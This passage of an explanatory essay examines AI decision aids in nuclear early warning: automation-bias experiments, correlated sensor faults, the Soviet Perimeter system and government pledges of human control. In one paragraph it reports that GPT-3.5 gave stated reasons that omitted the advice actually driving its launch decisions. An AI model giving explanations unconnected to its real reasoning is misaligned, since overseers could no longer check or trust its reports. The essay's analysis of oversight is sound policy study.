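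In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable in the first four rounds, 11 of 35 (31.4 percent) followed the recommendation. Only 3 of the 34 people with no AI (8.8 percent) launched, as did 4 of the 44 (9.1 percent) who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake earlier. The groups were so small that a handful of different choices would have changed the result considerably.

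The thesis had other limits. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human, so they may have deferred to the machine as they would to any apparent expert. But everyone had the same amount of time, and participants who had seen the machine fail did as well as those who had no machine, so at least for them, one lesson about how the system could go wrong made up for the short time limit.

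This fits an earlier finding by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A warning system with almost no false alarms could therefore leave its operators badly prepared when one does occur. Petrov, by contrast, had spent weeks debugging his computer.

In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, Pogrebna and Paul describe a more realistic exercise, which the European Leadership Network ran as a workshop. Military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis that included uncertain information and AI inputs. Researchers could use exercises like this to study how a group questions a machine, which they cannot do with a survey of individuals.

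### Podvig's doubt about the human check

Podvig had AI in mind when he reconstructed the June 1980 alarms in 2023. Officials often promise to keep a human "in the loop", so that a person must approve any use of nuclear weapons. Podvig agrees this is vital but thinks it guarantees very little. If officers in 1980 gave too much weight to random numbers on a screen, he asks, what would they have done with a polished assessment from a sophisticated AI? Calling NORAD might not have helped if its own staff didn't know how the software had produced the assessment.

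He does not think AI is unique in this respect, because computers already process everything a duty officer sees. He thinks the layout of the command system and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than the technology. If the people who write the procedures assume an attack could come at any minute, that assumption will also shape what officers regard as sound judgment.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) imagines what this could mean for an operator in 2028. He has always dealt with false alarms by comparing the warning with the sensor's settings and raw data, but new software denies him the raw data, and he has less than two minutes to report. The mechanism behind the scene is plausible. Because real attacks almost never happen, the software will be right every day when it reports none, and its operators may come to think it is more accurate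 than it is.

### If one program judged everything

A program that combined satellite, radar and intelligence data into one figure would remove several of the clues that helped officers in the past. They could no longer notice that a sensor had detected nothing, because the program would already have accounted for it. They might also no longer see an implausible missile count. Chatham House points out that programmers could make the algorithm consider the number of incoming missiles, so that it would discount a five-missile attack as Petrov did, but doubts that they could anticipate every situation.

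Two warnings are weaker evidence of an attack if the same fault can cause both. Suppose the odds of an attack before any warning are 1 to 1,000, and that each of two sources is 20 times as likely to report a launch in a real attack as in a false alarm. If the sources are independent, their reports together multiply the odds by 400, which gives a 29 percent chance of attack. If any fault that triggers one source also triggers the other, the second report adds nothing, so the odds are multiplied by only 20 and the chance is about 2 percent.

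A program that wrongly treats the sources as independent will display 29 percent. Nobody could find the mistake from that figure alone, however long they had. An officer who could see both reports might ask whether they had come through the same computer. Good designers would allow for the shared faults they knew about, but the faults of 1979 and 1980 surprised the people who ran the system.

Some substitutes for the lost clues are possible:

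- **Direct sensor displays.** Officers could keep the raw data on the same board as the program's verdict. This is the closest equivalent to what they had in 1980, and the most direct answer to Podvig. It works only if they still practise reading the raw data.
- **A second program.** Another team could build it with different methods and training data, and a disagreement would be a reason to doubt both. Two programs that depend on the same faulty feed would still agree.
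- **An account of the evidence.** The program could list which sensors support its verdict, which contradict it and which are out of service. A list taken straight from the sensors would be more useful than a written explanation.
- **Practice with failures.** Instructors could show crews convincing mistakes by the program, as the thesis did with its simulated AI.

Written explanations are a weak substitute because a model can give reasons that did not produce its answer. The thesis also tested GPT-3.5, a language model that is now outdated, on its scenarios. After receiving the AI's advice, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs, and in five of those nine its stated reasons did not mention the advice. Newer models may do better, but a fluent explanation would still need to be checked against the sensor data.

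None of these substitutes would help much if the officer had only seconds to use them, but they could be much faster than past searches. On 3 June 1980, staff spent many minutes looking for the source of data they already believed to be false. A program that recorded the path of each message might have found the source almost immediately.

### The case for better analysis

Software could also identify a false alarm before anyone had to worry about it. In several of the historical alarms, the people on duty lacked information that someone else already had. A program could compare a radar track with a catalogue of objects about to fall from orbit, or match a rocket to a launch notice filed a month earlier. It could calculate in advance when sunlight would line up with a satellite and a missile field. It could also compare the displays at every command post and immediately report any differences.

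If the program did this well, the resolution time would fall while the decision window stayed the same, so officers would have more time for whatever the program could not explain. Falcone and colleagues worry about machine learning's errors but accept that it could relieve some of the pressure from growing amounts of radar and intelligence data.

Recent conventional wars show that such software can save a lot of time. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven, an American system that finds targets with computer vision and combined data, let 20 people do the work of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These reports don't show that software can recognise a false attack. Maven also looks for targets that commanders expect to find, whereas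 a warning system looks for an event that has never happened.

Falcone and colleagues likewise argue that, with no real nuclear attacks to learn from, developers must train software on simulations, which depend on intelligence about enemy weapons. A program trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. The shortage of data is less severe than this suggests, though, because warning sensors record many real test launches and thousands of harmless detections. Software could learn a great deal from these records about what a false alarm looks like, but it would still lack a real example of a large attack.

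That suggests a fairly safe first use for AI would be to look for innocent explanations for alarms and show officers the evidence for them. But if the program removes the easy alarms without telling officers, they will see only the hard ones and lose the daily practice that crews had in 1980. It could also mistake a real attack for a false alarm, so officers would still need to see what it had dismissed.

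Leaders would not necessarily receive the time saved, either. A government could use the same analysis software to give the president longer to think, or to make launch on warning seem practical against missiles that are now too fast for it.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union found a different way to reduce the pressure to decide quickly. In the mid-1980s it brought into service Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership. In most accounts by people who knew the system, a human crew remained part of it, though Western writers often call it the Dead Hand and describe it as a doomsday machine.

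In those accounts, the leadership would activate Perimeter during a crisis. Its sensors would detect any nuclear explosions on Soviet soil while the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If there had been explosions and nobody answered, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a protected bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

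Valery Yarynich, a retired Strategic Rocket Forces colonel, argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that if the warning was real, retaliation would follow even if he died. A false alarm would produce no explosions, so the bunker crew would receive no authority to fire. Automation gave the leader time because its task was to establish that an attack had happened, which is much easier than predicting one.

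Much about Perimeter remains uncertain, including how reliable its sensors were and how much discretion the crew had. Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version, but accounts differ on how far they took it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but outsiders cannot tell what it does today. The design was also dangerous because a few junior officers might have to decide whether a war had begun if a nuclear accident happened just as communications failed during a crisis.

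The American proposal for a delayed strike has a similar purpose. Falcone and colleagues favour the version that James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, calls "decide under attack", in which the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false. Unlike Perimeter, this leaves the original decision with the president. Its weakness is that an enemy or a terrorist group might fake a warning on several systems, wait for the order and then cut communications to prevent the president from cancelling it. Falcone and colleagues reply that after a false warning nothing has been destroyed, so the president would have other ways to get through.

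### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the United States and China had said so together. The statement included no way to check compliance. It covered only the decision itself, so a fully automated warning system would not violate it as long as a person gave the order.

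The United States, Britain and France had already gone further. In a paper for the 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, they promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That year's American Nuclear Posture Review made a similar promise. "Informing" should include missile warning, because a warning would inform the president's decision.

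The American government put that wording into the first version of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left out the nuclear clause. Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, considers the 2018 review sufficient, which predates the pledge. As of late 2026, it is therefore uncertain how much the promise about "informing" still influences American policy.

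In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. A stricter bipartisan bill proposed in 2023 would have forbidden spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Both texts deal mainly with launching weapons. The act also protects the validation of orders, but it sets no standard for how well a person must understand a warning.

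The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024. A year later it adopted one on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which called for human control and oversight of such systems. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, voted against this one.

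Military leaders have openly said they want AI for analysis. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI would help his staff deal with growing amounts of data and speed up decisions, but that a human must always make them. Russia's 2026 assurance that human judgment plays a decisive role also does not rule out using AI in warning.

### What "human control" leaves open

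These promises all rule out a machine that launches missiles on its own, which no nuclear-armed state has said it wants. They are much less clear about whether it counts as human control when a person approves a machine's conclusion without being able to question it, as a Patriot crew did when it authorised the shot at the Tornado.

The endorsed version of the Political Declaration comes closest to addressing understanding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of those systems and can reduce automation bias. A provisional text from the UN group on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, similarly calls for states to detect and correct automation bias. Neither document specifies how much understanding is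 sufficient. An officer could know that a program sometimes makes mistakes and still be unable to tell whether it was making one at that moment.

Governments could define the term more precisely without revealing how their systems work. They could promise that duty officers will always see sensor data that has not passed through the program, or that an officer may report "I cannot explain this" without having to classify a warning as an attack or a false alarm. They could also require crews to show in exercises that they can overrule the program when it gives a wrong assessment that it rates as highly certain.

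None of the promises sets a minimum number of minutes for a person to examine a warning. Such a rule would be harder to keep, and a government that wanted to launch before an SLBM landed could not keep it. To guarantee time to think during an attack from close to the coast, a government would first have to decide not to launch on warning.
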